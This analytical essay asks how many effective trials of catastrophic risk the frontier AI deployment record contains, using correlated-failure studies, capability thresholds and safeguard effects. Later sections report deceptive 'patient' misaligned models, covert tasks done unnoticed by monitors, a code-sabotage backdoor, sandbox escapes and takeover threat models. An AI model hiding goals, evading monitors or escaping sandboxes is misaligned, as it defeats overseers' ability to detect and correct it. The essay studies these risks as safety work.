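A simplified version of the calculation shows how much testing the old record can replace. Suppose a flawed model would fail once in 1,000 conversations, and the assessor wants to be 99% confident that a new version is sound. Starting from 50% confidence, as someone might with an unfamiliar model, this takes about 4,600 conversations without a failure. If the old version's record justifies starting at 90%, it takes about 2,400, roughly half as many. This reduction applies only to flaws that ordinary conversations reveal.

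Retesting everything after each update is often impractical. *Safety Analysis of CPSs Over-the-air Updates* (2026) studied five updates to two driver-assistance features, one that adjusts a car's speed and one that keeps it in its lane. The updates allowed 11 new combinations of software. The full set of 224 tests took 59 hours of simulation, so running it on all 11 would take about 650 hours. Testing only the feature that changed may not be safe, because an update to one part can affect how the whole car behaves.

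*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) recommends identifying which evidence a change affects and collecting only that evidence again. This is easier when engineers can identify the component they changed. A new version of a language model usually comes from further training, which can alter behaviour that nobody meant to change, so its developer can find out what stayed the same only by testing.

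### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

Another company's model might seem closer to an independent trial, since different people trained it on different computers. Engineers once hoped for similar independence in ordinary software. In N-version programming, several teams write a program from the same specification, and a computer runs all the programs and takes the majority answer. If each of three programs fails independently once in 1,000 cases, the majority will be wrong only about three times in a million.

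*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports a test of this idea. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs that used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Their instructors told them not to discuss the work with each other. The researchers accepted only programs that passed 200 random tests, then ran them all on the same million cases.

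Six of the 27 programs never failed, and the others were right in more than 99% of cases. But two or more programs failed on the same case 1,255 times, compared with about 126 expected if their failures were independent. In two cases, eight programs failed.

The programmers had made some of the same mistakes. For example, each program had to determine whether three points lay on a straight line, which can be done by measuring the angle at one of them. The angle is 180 degrees if that point is in the middle and zero if it is at the end, but more than one programmer checked for only one of these values. Each common fault that Knight and Leveson had found by then occurred in programs from both universities, and the program by the most experienced real-time programmer contained several of them.

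Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of describing it inaccurately. The original paper was cautious about its scope. The experiment covered one small program, and the researchers claimed only that using several versions might be less reliable than the theory predicted, not that it was useless.

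### The same experiment with coding agents

Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus gave the same specification to AI agents (*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, 2026). They tried 69 combinations of agent system, model and programming language, drawn from five agent systems, 23 models and three languages. The models came from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Of the 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 acceptance tests.

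These programs were also good, and 27 of them made no mistakes in a million cases. But at least two programs failed on the same case 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if they failed independently. The most common fault was in finding the smallest circle that encloses three points. Many programs instead calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can be much larger if the points form a long, thin triangle. Agents from different companies made this mistake, and it appeared in all three programming languages.

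The mistake was widespread, but none of the accepted programs written by OpenAI's Codex agent failed in any case. Failures were therefore only partly dependent across companies, and combining programs still helped. When Ron and colleagues let every possible group of three programs vote, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, and the worst group failed 419 times. Voting can remove a mistake that only one program in the group makes, but two programs that share a mistake outvote the correct one.

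*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) measured the same effect across 224 programming problems and twelve models. Groups of three programs achieved 43% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. When all three came from the same model, the figure fell below 30%. A second company's model is thus a better check than a second attempt by the same model, but much worse than an independent check.

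### Ten agents, two votes

Researchers have found similar dependence when models answer questions. They usually record which questions each model gets wrong and calculate the correlation between these errors for each pair of models. The formula for effective trials then gives the number of independent voters that the group is equivalent to.

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) simulated a market in which agents bet on which of two answers was correct. Ten copies of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, had an error correlation of 0.70, so together they were worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. Using forty copies did not make the market more accurate.

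The researchers then compared four small models from different developers. The error correlation was 0.68 between runs of the same model and 0.40 between runs of different models. With a correlation of 0.40, ten agents count as about 2.2 independent ones. The questions came from a benchmark about common misconceptions, which may have made the models look more alike than they would on other subjects.

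Larger models did no better in another study. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 1,000 pairs of sentences. The models had to decide whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli counted an answer as correct if it matched the most common answer among 100 people.

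The nine models' votes were equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of the pairs, but if their errors were independent, we would expect this to happen less than once. Their majority vote was right 72% of the time, barely more often than the best single model. Nine independent judges of the same quality would have been right about 94% of the time. By the same measure, the human annotators' votes were equivalent to 5.8 independent votes, so people also make similar mistakes to one another, but less often than these models did.

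Two further studies compared closely related models with more distant ones. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of models and prompts to check product descriptions for online shops, and found that together they were worth about 2.6 independent votes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten open-weight models were worth 3.5 independent votes when they judged which of two answers was better.

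| Study | Error correlation between close relatives | Between different models | Most votes that different models could be worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Begin and colleagues | 0.68 (same model) | 0.40 | 2.5 |
| *SynthAVE* | 0.53 (same family) | 0.34 (different families) | 2.9 |
| *Agreement Overstates Evidence* | 0.36 to 0.39 (same training, different random seed) | 0.24 | 4.2 |
| Kohli | Not separated | 0.39 (nine models, seven families) | 2.6 |

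The last column is the ceiling of 1/ρ. The studies used different tasks, so the rows aren't directly comparable, but within each of the first three, closely related models shared more mistakes than other models did.

A random seed determines the random choices made during training, such as the order of the examples. Two judges that differed only in their seeds had an error correlation below 0.4, so they often made errors on different questions. A developer who repeats the same training therefore can't assume the new model will have the same weaknesses as the old one.

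### Why companies' models resemble each other

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) lists what models from different companies may have in common. The most basic is training data. Developers collect much of their training text from the same public websites, books and code, so their models can learn the same errors. Ghanem cites an analysis of about 331,000 computer programs written by nine models. At least 62% of the programs had security flaws, and the models made broadly the same mistakes.

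Different models can also derive from the same earlier model. A developer may start from another company's open-weight model, or train a new model on an existing model's answers, which is called distillation. If those answers contain an error, the new model can reproduce it. Two products with different names may therefore be closely related, and their users would have no way of knowing.

Training methods are another shared influence. After a model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it to give the kinds of answers that people or other models rate highly. Begin and colleagues measured the effect of this step on Tulu 3, a family of models whose developer published versions from before and after it. The error correlation between copies rose from 0.56 to 0.80 in the small model and from 0.47 to 0.75 in a larger one. The experiment compared copies of one model, so it doesn't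 show that the same step makes different companies' models more alike. But it undermines the idea that training a model to behave well makes its copies more independent.

Companies may also connect their models to the same tools or use the same software to run them as agents. Ghanem thinks choosing a different company changes the training procedure and some of a model's ancestry, but usually leaves much of the data in common.

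*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) tests whether models' writing can predict how independent their failures will be. Tieman and Markou asked 38 models the same open-ended questions and ran the answers through a compression program. If two models write in similar patterns, the program can store their answers together in less space. They then compared the models' wrong answers on ten other sets of questions.

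Pairs of models whose writing patterns differed more shared fewer wrong answers. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the highest possible agreement, the average fell from 0.167 for the most similar pairs to 0.086 for the least similar, which is still above chance. The relationship was modest, and on six of the ten question sets it was too uncertain to rule out no effect. Still, a model's writing patterns may be a better guide to its independence than which company developed it.

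### How much agreement comes from hard questions?

Differences in difficulty between questions can be enough to make unrelated models look dependent. Suppose half the questions in a test are easy and half are hard. Each of two models gets 10% of the easy ones and 50% of the hard ones wrong, and on any given question their errors are independent. Each model is wrong on 30% of questions overall, but both are wrong on 13%, compared with the 9% we would get by multiplying their overall error rates. Their errors have a correlation of 0.19 across the whole test.

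*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) argues that this may explain much of the reported similarity between models. The paper reanalyses the results of 72 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions, and of 451 models on a harder set. Earlier researchers had compared the models' agreement with the level expected from their overall accuracy. When Jo and colleagues also allowed for each question's difficulty, the correlations shrank considerably, and some became slightly negative.

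The result also depended on which models were included. OpenAI's models seemed independent when analyzed alone, but the similarity between them reappeared as the researchers added models from other companies. This happened because the analysis had to infer each question's difficulty from the models' own answers. Similarity is therefore hardest to detect when all the available models share a blind spot, because the analysis attributes their shared errors to the difficulty of the questions.

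Jo and colleagues also proved that a sufficiently flexible account of difficulty can explain any pattern of agreement. So an analyst can't measure how dependent two models are without first deciding how much agreement to expect from independent ones.

Kohli measured each question's difficulty by how much the 100 people who had answered it disagreed, rather than inferring it from the models. On the main set of questions, difficulty explained only 7% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges. Dividing the questions more finely by difficulty raised the figure to about 14%, and in the other data sets difficulty could explain up to about a third of the gap. This supports the view that the models share weaknesses of their own, although questions that divide people aren't always hard for models.

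Whether to remove the effect of difficulty depends on the question. An analyst who wants to know whether shared training data makes models fail together has to remove it. But a company that uses one model to check another has a problem if both fail on the same question, whatever the reason. Knight and Leveson took this practical view of their programs. The same applies to deployment records. If an impossible task and an open internet connection would lead most companies' models to attack outsiders, that situation is a common cause of failure even if the models share no training data. The objection therefore weakens explanations of why models fail together more than it weakens the evidence that they do.

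### From wrong answers to dangerous behaviour

Studies of correlated errors measure whether models get the same questions wrong, which is only indirect evidence about whether they share dangerous behaviour. To count different companies' models as separate trials of catastrophe-level risk, we would need to know whether training tends to give them the same dangerous flaws. Two models could make identical mistakes in geometry even though only one of them would ever break into a stranger's computer. Two models could also know quite different things but share a dangerous tendency because both companies rewarded persistence in the same way.

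AISI's tests provide a little direct evidence. Models from two companies, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, both acted against outsiders, though at very different rates. The other five models never did, but each had only about nine runs. A model that failed as often as Sol, in 3% of runs, would have no failures in nine runs about 77% of the time, so the results don't establish that those five were safer than Sol.

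Sabotage could also give several companies' models the same dangerous flaw. Ghanem cites research showing that an attacker can plant harmful examples in public training data at modest cost. If several companies collected the same examples, their models could acquire the same hidden behaviour. Anthropic has safeguards against such attacks but says it cannot definitively rule them out.

Very rare failures are even harder to compare. In the NASA paper *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the failure rates that life-critical software must achieve. Suppose two programs each fail once in a million cases. If they fail independently, they will fail together once in a trillion cases. Even if they fail together ten times as often, a tester would need about 100 billion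 cases to expect one joint failure. When the possible failure is a dangerous flaw in a whole model, each case is another trained model, and AI companies have released only a few dozen at the frontier.

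## Which deployments could have ended in catastrophe at all?

Even among the few dozen frontier models released so far, some could not have caused a catastrophe however people used them, so they were not trials of catastrophe-level risk. For example, a model that knows too little biology to help with a weapon will pass every test of whether it would help.

A use of an AI system tests a catastrophic risk only if the model is capable of the harm, has the access and opportunity to cause it, such as a connection to the controls of a power grid, and operates under safeguards that could fail. If any of these conditions is missing, the use could not have ended in catastrophe and does not count as a trial.

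Suppose people have had a billion conversations with an old model that couldn't help anyone make a biological weapon. Its successor can, and a thousand people have seriously tried and failed to get that help from it. An analyst who counts every conversation as a trial will put the chance of success at no more than three in a billion. The correct bound is three in a thousand, because only the attempts with the new model could have succeeded. Another billion conversations with the old model would halve the analyst's bound without changing the correct one.

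A model can also be partly capable of causing a catastrophe. If an attempt with the old model was a thousandth as likely to succeed as an attempt with the new one, a thousand old attempts would count as about one new attempt. But nobody has measured this ratio for catastrophes.

A more capable model also has more opportunities to cause serious harm, because people trust it with harder work. The records of earlier models come from easier work. In April 2026 Anthropic called Mythos Preview the best-aligned model it had released, but said it probably also posed the greatest alignment-related risk. Anthropic compared the model to an experienced mountain guide, who may be more careful than a novice but still put clients in more danger, because people hire experienced guides for harder climbs.

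### When did models become capable enough?

OpenAI and Anthropic define levels of dangerous capability and announce which models they place at each level. Their documents therefore give rough dates for when a deployment record could start to count as evidence about catastrophic risk.

| Date | Model | Developer's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| 5 February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | OpenAI treats it as High in cybersecurity, as a precaution |
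| 9 June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic treats it as CB-1 but judges that it falls short of CB-2 |
| August 2026 | Astra | OpenAI cannot rule out that it is Critical in cybersecurity |
| 1 September 2026 | Astra | OpenAI designates it Critical |

OpenAI's High level for cybersecurity covers models that remove the bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model the company treated as High at launch. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model reached that level, but it was the first to pass all three of the company's benchmarks. GPT-5.2-Codex had been too inconsistent to pass them all.

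A Critical model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack from a general instruction. When OpenAI first said Astra might be Critical, it had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as only High. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the evidence that decided Astra's rating, including a test in which Astra built an attack that took control of a computer when a hardened browser opened a file.

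Anthropic's levels for chemical and biological weapons depend on whom the model could help. A CB-1 model can significantly help people with a basic technical education, such as a science degree, make and use known weapons that could kill on a catastrophic scale. A CB-2 model can replace the rare specialists a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon.

Anthropic judged in its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5 that the model did not reach CB-2, but called this much less clear than for earlier models. The strongest evidence that it did came from an exercise in protecting crops from an engineered disease. Two of the three teams of general biologists who used Mythos 5 did better than all three teams that included plant disease specialists.

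Anthropic reached the same verdict on Mythos 5.2 in November. The blogger thezvi agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* but complained that Anthropic had not said what result would have changed its mind.

These dates may be too early or too late. A developer may apply a precautionary label before a model has the capability, or fail to notice what skilled users can do with an older model. For biology, the record probably starts before June 2026. By February, OpenAI was treating its GPT-5 series as High in that field, and Anthropic had put filters against chemical and biological weapons on all its recent frontier models before it released Mythos 5.

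Reaching a level also doesn't mean that every failure would be a catastrophe. A model at the High level could help criminals empty a company's bank account, which would be serious but far from irreversible.

### Attacks, accidents and disloyal models

OpenAI plans for two ways Astra could cause severe harm. Someone could use it to attack others, or the model could take unauthorised actions itself. Anthropic's assessments of misalignment exclude deliberate misuse and honest mistakes, which can cause unintended harm. Attacks, accidents and models that act against their developers therefore need separate counts, and each count needs its own definition of a trial.

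For deliberate misuse, a trial is a serious attempt by an attacker who could succeed with the model's help. A student's question about how nerve gas works does not count as a trial, and neither do requests for homework help, however many there are. As models improve, more people could succeed with their help, and at CB-1 a science graduate might be able to.

Nobody knows how many serious attempts there have been. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reports that Anthropic blocked scientists whose use could have supported weapons development. Their work counts as one attempt if they were building a weapon together, however many conversations it took, and as none if their research was legitimate.

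Separate attackers may not be independent trials either, since they get advice from the same model. Anthropic asked five teams, each with a biologist, an operations expert and an experienced AI user, to plan a catastrophic biological attack with help from Mythos 5. All five chose the same main class of agent, and reviewers found critical gaps in every plan. If the five failures were independent, they would put an upper bound of 45% on the chance that a plan has no critical gaps. Five similar plans are weaker evidence than that, because a later model that helps one team fill a gap may help the others fill it too.

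For accidents, a trial is an occasion when a mistake in a critical system could have led to disaster. OpenAI warns that an agent told to "clean the folder" may delete files the user needed. By default, though, its Codex agents cannot access the internet and can change files only in the current project. An agent with those restrictions could destroy a week's work, but it could not reach a hospital's records. Users can lift the restrictions, so counting trials would require knowing how many did so and what their agents could then reach.

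Even in a critical system, most of an agent's actions may not count as trials. Suppose an agent runs a water treatment plant for a year and makes a million routine adjustments. Twice that year a sensor fails, and a wrong response would let untreated water into the supply. For this kind of accident, the year contains two trials. If a hundred plants each have two such failures and use the same model and the same kind of sensor, their 200 trials will be partly dependent.

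For the risk that a model acts against its developers, each model version that had a real opportunity to do so is a trial. A version that had the opportunity and did nothing still counts, because the main thing being tested is whether the model makes an attempt. With deliberate misuse, there is nothing to test until someone attempts it.

The model version is the natural unit to count as a trial if the model has what Anthropic calls coherent misalignment, in which the same harmful goals influence most of what it does. All instances would then share those goals, and a thousand similar opportunities to act on them would reveal little more than the first few. Anthropic contrasts this with context-dependent misalignment, in which only some circumstances bring out the harmful behaviour. One version can then provide several trials, because each new kind of high-stakes situation could bring out harmful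 behaviour that the others did not.

A version can also be a trial of one danger but not another. Mythos Preview had the opportunity to take most of the harmful actions Anthropic considered, such as undermining safety research inside the company. But only a few customers had access to it, so Anthropic left out dangers that depended on wider use. When the company made Fable 5 generally available in June, it had to consider whether the model might undermine research at other AI developers or decisions in major governments.

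Some of these opportunities come before release, so a record of public use would miss them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards for a High model before deployment, but for a Critical model it requires them during development too. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages of widening access, from sealed-off research to use by employees and then by the public. Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally before any customer had it, and later admitted that it had not known at the time how risky the model was.

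The result of a trial may also take years to appear. The actions Anthropic considered include planting hidden weaknesses in code and corrupting the training data of future models. If a model did either in April 2026, the catastrophe might come only when a later, more powerful model exploited it. The absence of a catastrophe so far is weak evidence that no such sabotage happened, so a clean record for this kind of failure depends on someone having looked for the sabotage.

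### What safeguards take out of the record

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights. Anthropic released Fable to the public with filters that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity, and gave Mythos to a small number of trusted partners without those filters. The people most likely to attempt an attack were using the filtered version, and the trusted partners had little reason to attempt one. So both models can have long records with no incidents but few trials of misuse.

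The filters also move the most informative conversations into another model's record. When a request in the Claude app triggers one of Fable's filters, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* explains that the company similarly sent high-risk traffic from GPT-5.3-Codex to the less capable GPT-5.2. Suppose a new model receives a million requests, of which 100 come from serious attackers, and a filter diverts 99 of those. The model's record will show nearly a million clean conversations, only one of which tested what it would do for an attacker.

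A clean record with safeguards is evidence about the model and its safeguards together. Suppose a safeguard stops 99 of every 100 attempts, and every attempt that gets past it ends in catastrophe. 200 attempts in a row would still have a 13% chance of causing no harm, so a clean record of that length can't rule out even the most dangerous model possible. Without the safeguard, that model would fail on the first attempt, and 200 clean attempts by any model would put its chance of failure per attempt below 1.5%.

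A developer needs the combined evidence to decide whether to keep a guarded product on the market. But that evidence applies only as long as the safeguards stay the same, and they change often. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that Anthropic cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% in August because too many harmless requests had triggered them. In November, Fable 5.2 blocked about 40% fewer biology requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

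Anthropic says the filters in Fable 5.2 are as robust as before. If so, the newly permitted requests are harmless and the older record still applies. If some dangerous requests now also get through, the older record comes from a better-protected system than the one people are using.

The same problem arises if someone steals the weights. Anthropic thinks a determined, well-funded state could have a significant chance of accessing Mythos 5's biological capabilities without safeguards. The public record of Fable 5 would then be nearly irrelevant, because it contains no such attempts.

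A safeguard can also be missing without the developer noticing. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, describes a gap that lasted 11 months. The users were contractors whom Anthropic was paying to help improve its models, so unless some of them were trying to make a weapon, the gap contains no trials of misuse. The absence of a catastrophe would put the risk below 1 in 44 million per exchange only if all 133 million exchanges counted as trials of the models without filters.

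Anthropic still had good reason to take the gap seriously, since it could have given a capable attacker an opening. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic retroactively raised its risk rating for known chemical and biological weapons after discovering the gap, though the new rating was still no higher than "low".

### A model that waits

Even a capable version with weak safeguards and a real opportunity may leave an uninformative record. Anthropic concedes that a model could have harmful goals and decide that it must not get caught. Such a model might do nothing harmful for months after release, or act only in ways nobody would notice. Its good behaviour would not be enough to show that its intentions were good.

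Suppose that, before release, a developer thinks a new model is 90% likely to be safe, 9% likely to have harmful goals that it pursues carelessly, and 1% likely to have harmful goals that it waits to pursue. A careless model would almost certainly get caught within a year, while a safe model and a waiting model would both have clean records.

| Kind of model | Before release | After a clean year |
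|---|---|---|
| Safe | 90% | 98.9% |
| Harmful and careless | 9% | 0% |
| Harmful and patient | 1% | 1.1% |

The clean year reduced the total chance of harmful goals from 10% to 1.1%. But all the remaining danger comes from the patient model, which is now slightly more likely than before. A second clean year wouldn't change these probabilities, since the safe and patient models would both pass it too. The remaining risk estimate therefore depends on whether the initial 1% for the patient model was reasonable.

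Anthropic argues that the chance of a model being harmful but waiting to act should be very small for models up to Opus 4.6, because it believes they were too poor at hiding things. If its training tended to produce such models, Anthropic would also expect some of them to have made revealing mistakes. Its limited work examining models' internal workings adds some reassurance.

Tests of covert ability partly support this. In one, Anthropic gives a model a secret task alongside its ordinary work while a monitor watches. When they reasoned at length, models before Mythos Preview almost never completed the secret task unnoticed, and Mythos Preview did so about 3.8% of the time. In another test, Anthropic tells a model to protect a password, and a second AI tries to extract it over a long conversation. No recent model could reliably keep the password secret.

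The password test is closer to the case of a model that waits. Such a model only has to avoid revealing its goal, including in the written reasoning that developers can read, and doesn't have to carry out complicated sabotage under observation. Anthropic notes that its tests may make secrecy unrealistically hard, because the secret is written in the model's instructions and the model can easily repeat it by accident. A goal that exists only in the weights might be easier to keep secret.

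A mistake in training could also have made models better at hiding their reasoning. In about 8% of the training exercises for Mythos Preview, the scoring software had access to the model's private reasoning, which Anthropic had meant to keep out of the scoring. A model that gets a lower score for revealing a bad intention may learn to leave that intention out of its reasoning. The same error affected Opus 4.6, one of the models that Anthropic's argument covers. Anthropic doesn't know how much difference the error made.

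In another exercise, Anthropic's researchers trained a model to put faults into code, but only after it had used the same memory file in several sessions. The company's standard audit did not detect this model. Anthropic replies that the model would have done no harm under its current working conditions, and that it never claimed its audits could find such rare behaviour. Both replies are fair, but the model's harmless record could have ended as soon as those conditions changed.

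The argument is harder to make for newer models. One of the main claims in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. The report also acknowledges, as a limitation of its assessment, that these capabilities may be stronger than Anthropic believes.

### Can anyone test for this in advance?

Carmakers can crash-test a new car because the test car is almost identical to the ones they sell. Satellite engineers have a harder job because they can't fully reproduce years of radiation and weightlessness on the ground, but a satellite can't deliberately behave well on the ground and badly in orbit.

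Some researchers compare a very capable AI to a satellite that runs one program in test mode and a different one after launch, and whose engineers may only ever test the first. They think the AI's case would be worse because it would recognise a real chance to seize control, so its behaviour without such a chance would not show what it would do with one.

One answer is to build tests so realistic that the AI can't tell them from a real opportunity, though sceptics doubt that anyone can do this for a takeover of the world. Another answer is that models with a small chance of success will come before models with a large one. A model that tries to seize control with a 1% chance of succeeding will probably fail and give its developers a warning. But only a reckless model would try at those odds, so acting on the warning could remove the reckless models and leave developers with the ones patient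 enough to wait for a better chance.

More optimistic researchers accept that a model's good behaviour without power doesn't prove how it would behave with power. They think the difference is frightening mainly if the model is working against its developers. If it isn't, they see no particular reason for things to go wrong just when it becomes able to take over. Developers could therefore study weaker models, learn how to prevent hostility, and check whether their methods work while mistakes are still survivable.

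The sceptics reply that a lot would change at around the same time. The AI might become smarter than its overseers, gain options it never had in training, and design its own successors. Developers would foresee some of these changes and test for them, but others would surprise them and defeat some of their safety measures. The optimists answer that AI systems rarely change in so many ways at once, and that good safety measures back each other up.

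Whether backup measures are enough depends on whether they fail independently. Suppose three safety measures each have a two-thirds chance of still working after the changes. If they fail independently, the chance of success is 30% when the developers need all three and 96% when any one is enough. But if all three rely on the model revealing its intentions in its written reasoning, they will all fail if it stops doing so, and the chance that at least one works may be no better than 67%.

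Recent results show how hard it can be to tell whether a model behaves better or is just more suspicious of being tested. Anthropic put its models in more than 1,800 situations in a deliberately weakened sandbox, most of which they could solve only by escaping. Mythos 5 used files or passwords from outside the sandbox in 39% of them, Mythos 5.1 in 21%, and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. But Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 also more often expressed suspicion that they were being tested than any other recent Claude model did. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic considers their real-world behaviour harder to predict for this reason, and that the company also relies on internal transcripts, outside testers and studies of the models' inner workings.

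## How many effective trials does the frontier record contain?

If a dangerous flaw belongs to a whole model version, a billion conversations with that version count as only about one trial of how often developers produce such a flaw. The claim that the entire record of frontier AI amounts to a handful of trials for catastrophe-level risks rests on this reasoning. We can check the claim by counting the versions and then changing one assumption at a time.

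### Nineteen record holders

A list of the models that were the most capable in the world when they appeared is a better starting point than a list of every release, because most models were weaker on release than others already in use, and many of those tested nothing new. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, combines each model's results on many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. On this index, 18 models set a new record between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. GPT-6 Astra set another in September, bringing the total to 19.

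The total has probably risen since then. According to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released flagship models within ten days that month. Even if several of those models set records, 25 is a generous estimate for the whole list.

Some models set records by margins too small to mean much. GPT-5 Pro beat GPT-5 by 0.3 points, although its score is uncertain by about two points. In another table from Epoch AI, Fable 5 scores slightly below GPT-5.5 Pro, so it would not be on the list. The exact total matters less than whether the conclusion would hold with several more or fewer models.

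### From versions to generations

Many of the record holders are close relatives. If we group them by product name, the 19 models belong to eight families:

| Family | Record holders | From GPT-5.3 Codex on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o | |
| Claude 3 | Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | |
| OpenAI's o series | o1-mini, o1, o3, o3-pro | |
| Gemini 2.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5, GPT-5 Pro, GPT-5.2 Pro, GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 Pro, GPT-5.5 Pro | GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 Pro, GPT-5.5 Pro |
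| Gemini 3 | Gemini 3 Pro | |
| Claude 5 | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Fable 5 |
| GPT-6 | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Astra |

The record contains ten effective trials if GPT-4o counts as a new generation after GPT-4, and o3 after o1. If only one step in training was big enough to matter, there are two trials. The first is the models before OpenAI's o1 series, and the second is the reasoning models since, which work through a problem before answering. The count of two has some support, because Epoch AI found that the record has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning.

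Outsiders can't settle the matter, because developers rarely publish how they trained a model. Epoch AI has an estimate of the computing power used to train GPT-5, which it labels speculative, but none for the five later record holders in the same family. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models, inferred from Fable 5's accuracy on a knowledge test that the model could be larger than Anthropic's earlier public models. This is weak evidence that Fable 5 belongs to a new generation.

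### Only the models that could have done it

The right-hand column applies the capability condition to one kind of harm, large-scale hacking. It starts with GPT-5.3 Codex because that was the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. This leaves five record holders from three families.

There is good evidence that the later ones belong there. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found GPT-5.5 could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would take an expert an estimated 20 hours. The institute's testers also needed only six hours to find a general method for bypassing the model's safeguards. OpenAI says it fixed the problem, but the institute could not properly check the final version. Anthropic says Fable 5's class of models presents significant risks, and OpenAI says Astra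 meets its Critical threshold.

The cut-off is still rough. GPT-5.2 Pro scored only about a point less than GPT-5.3 Codex on Epoch AI's index, so the capability can't have appeared suddenly between them. The list of record holders also omits Claude Mythos Preview, which was clearly capable enough. Including it would raise the count to six.

The count is different for other kinds of harm. OpenAI treats its whole GPT-5 series as High in biology, so eight record holders would pass a filter for biological weapons. It may be that no model released so far could have succeeded in seizing control from humans. The number of trials would then be zero, and the clean record would be no evidence about that risk.

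### A model with two probabilities

To turn these counts into a bound, suppose each version has probability q of being dangerous, meaning that it would cause a catastrophe in some situation that could realistically arise. A dangerous version is detected during deployment with probability s, either because it causes the catastrophe or because someone catches it trying, and a safe version is never mistaken for a dangerous one.

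The chance that a given version turns out to be dangerous and also reveals itself is q × s, so the chance that it leaves a clean record is 1 − qs. If J versions are independent, all of them leave clean records with probability (1 − qs)^J. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for q gives the highest value that a clean record leaves open:

q ≤ (1 − 0.05^(1/J)) / s.

When s is 1, this is the ordinary zero-failure bound with versions as trials. A smaller s raises the bound, because some dangerous versions would have gone unnoticed.

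| Independent versions (J) | How to arrive at this count | Bound if s = 1 | Bound if s = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | All record holders, with room for recent ones | 11% | 23% |
| 10 | Generations, finely divided | 26% | 52% |
| 5 | Record holders capable of large-scale hacking | 45% | 90% |
| 3 | The generations those five belong to | 63% | None |

The formula gives more than 100% in the last cell, so the record rules nothing out. Even if all three versions were dangerous, each would have a 50% chance of staying hidden, and all three would stay hidden one time in eight.

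### What more conversations add

Another conversation with an existing model can't raise J, but it can raise s, because a dangerous version with more opportunities to cause harm is more likely to reveal itself. Suppose a dangerous version would reveal itself on one in every 1,000 occasions when the harm was possible. After n such occasions, s is 1 − 0.999^n. The table shows the effect for ten independent versions with the same amount of use:

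| Relevant occasions per version | s | Bound on q |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | None |
| 500 | 39% | 66% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 41% |
| 3,000 | 95% | 27% |
| 1,000,000 | 100% | 26% |

People who point to the amount of use are therefore partly right. Ten versions that hardly anyone had used would provide no evidence. The first few thousand relevant occasions bring the bound down to about 27%, but the next million barely lower it further.

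If a quarter of dangerous versions would act dangerously only under a condition that has not yet arisen, s can't exceed 75% however much people use them, so the bound for ten versions can't fall below 35%.

The newest models also have the least exposure. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* counts 17 changes of leader since February 2024, with a median stay at the top of about seven weeks. People keep using a model after another overtakes it, so its s can keep rising. But the most capable model, which probably has the most potential for harm, has usually been in public use for only a few weeks.

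### How much does correlation remove?

So far the calculation has treated the versions as independent. When researchers compared wrong answers from different models, they found correlations between about 0.24 and 0.40. If ten versions have a correlation of 0.4, they are worth

10 / (1 + 9 × 0.4) = 10 / 4.6 ≈ 2.2

independent versions, and the bound with s = 1 rises from 26% to about 75%.

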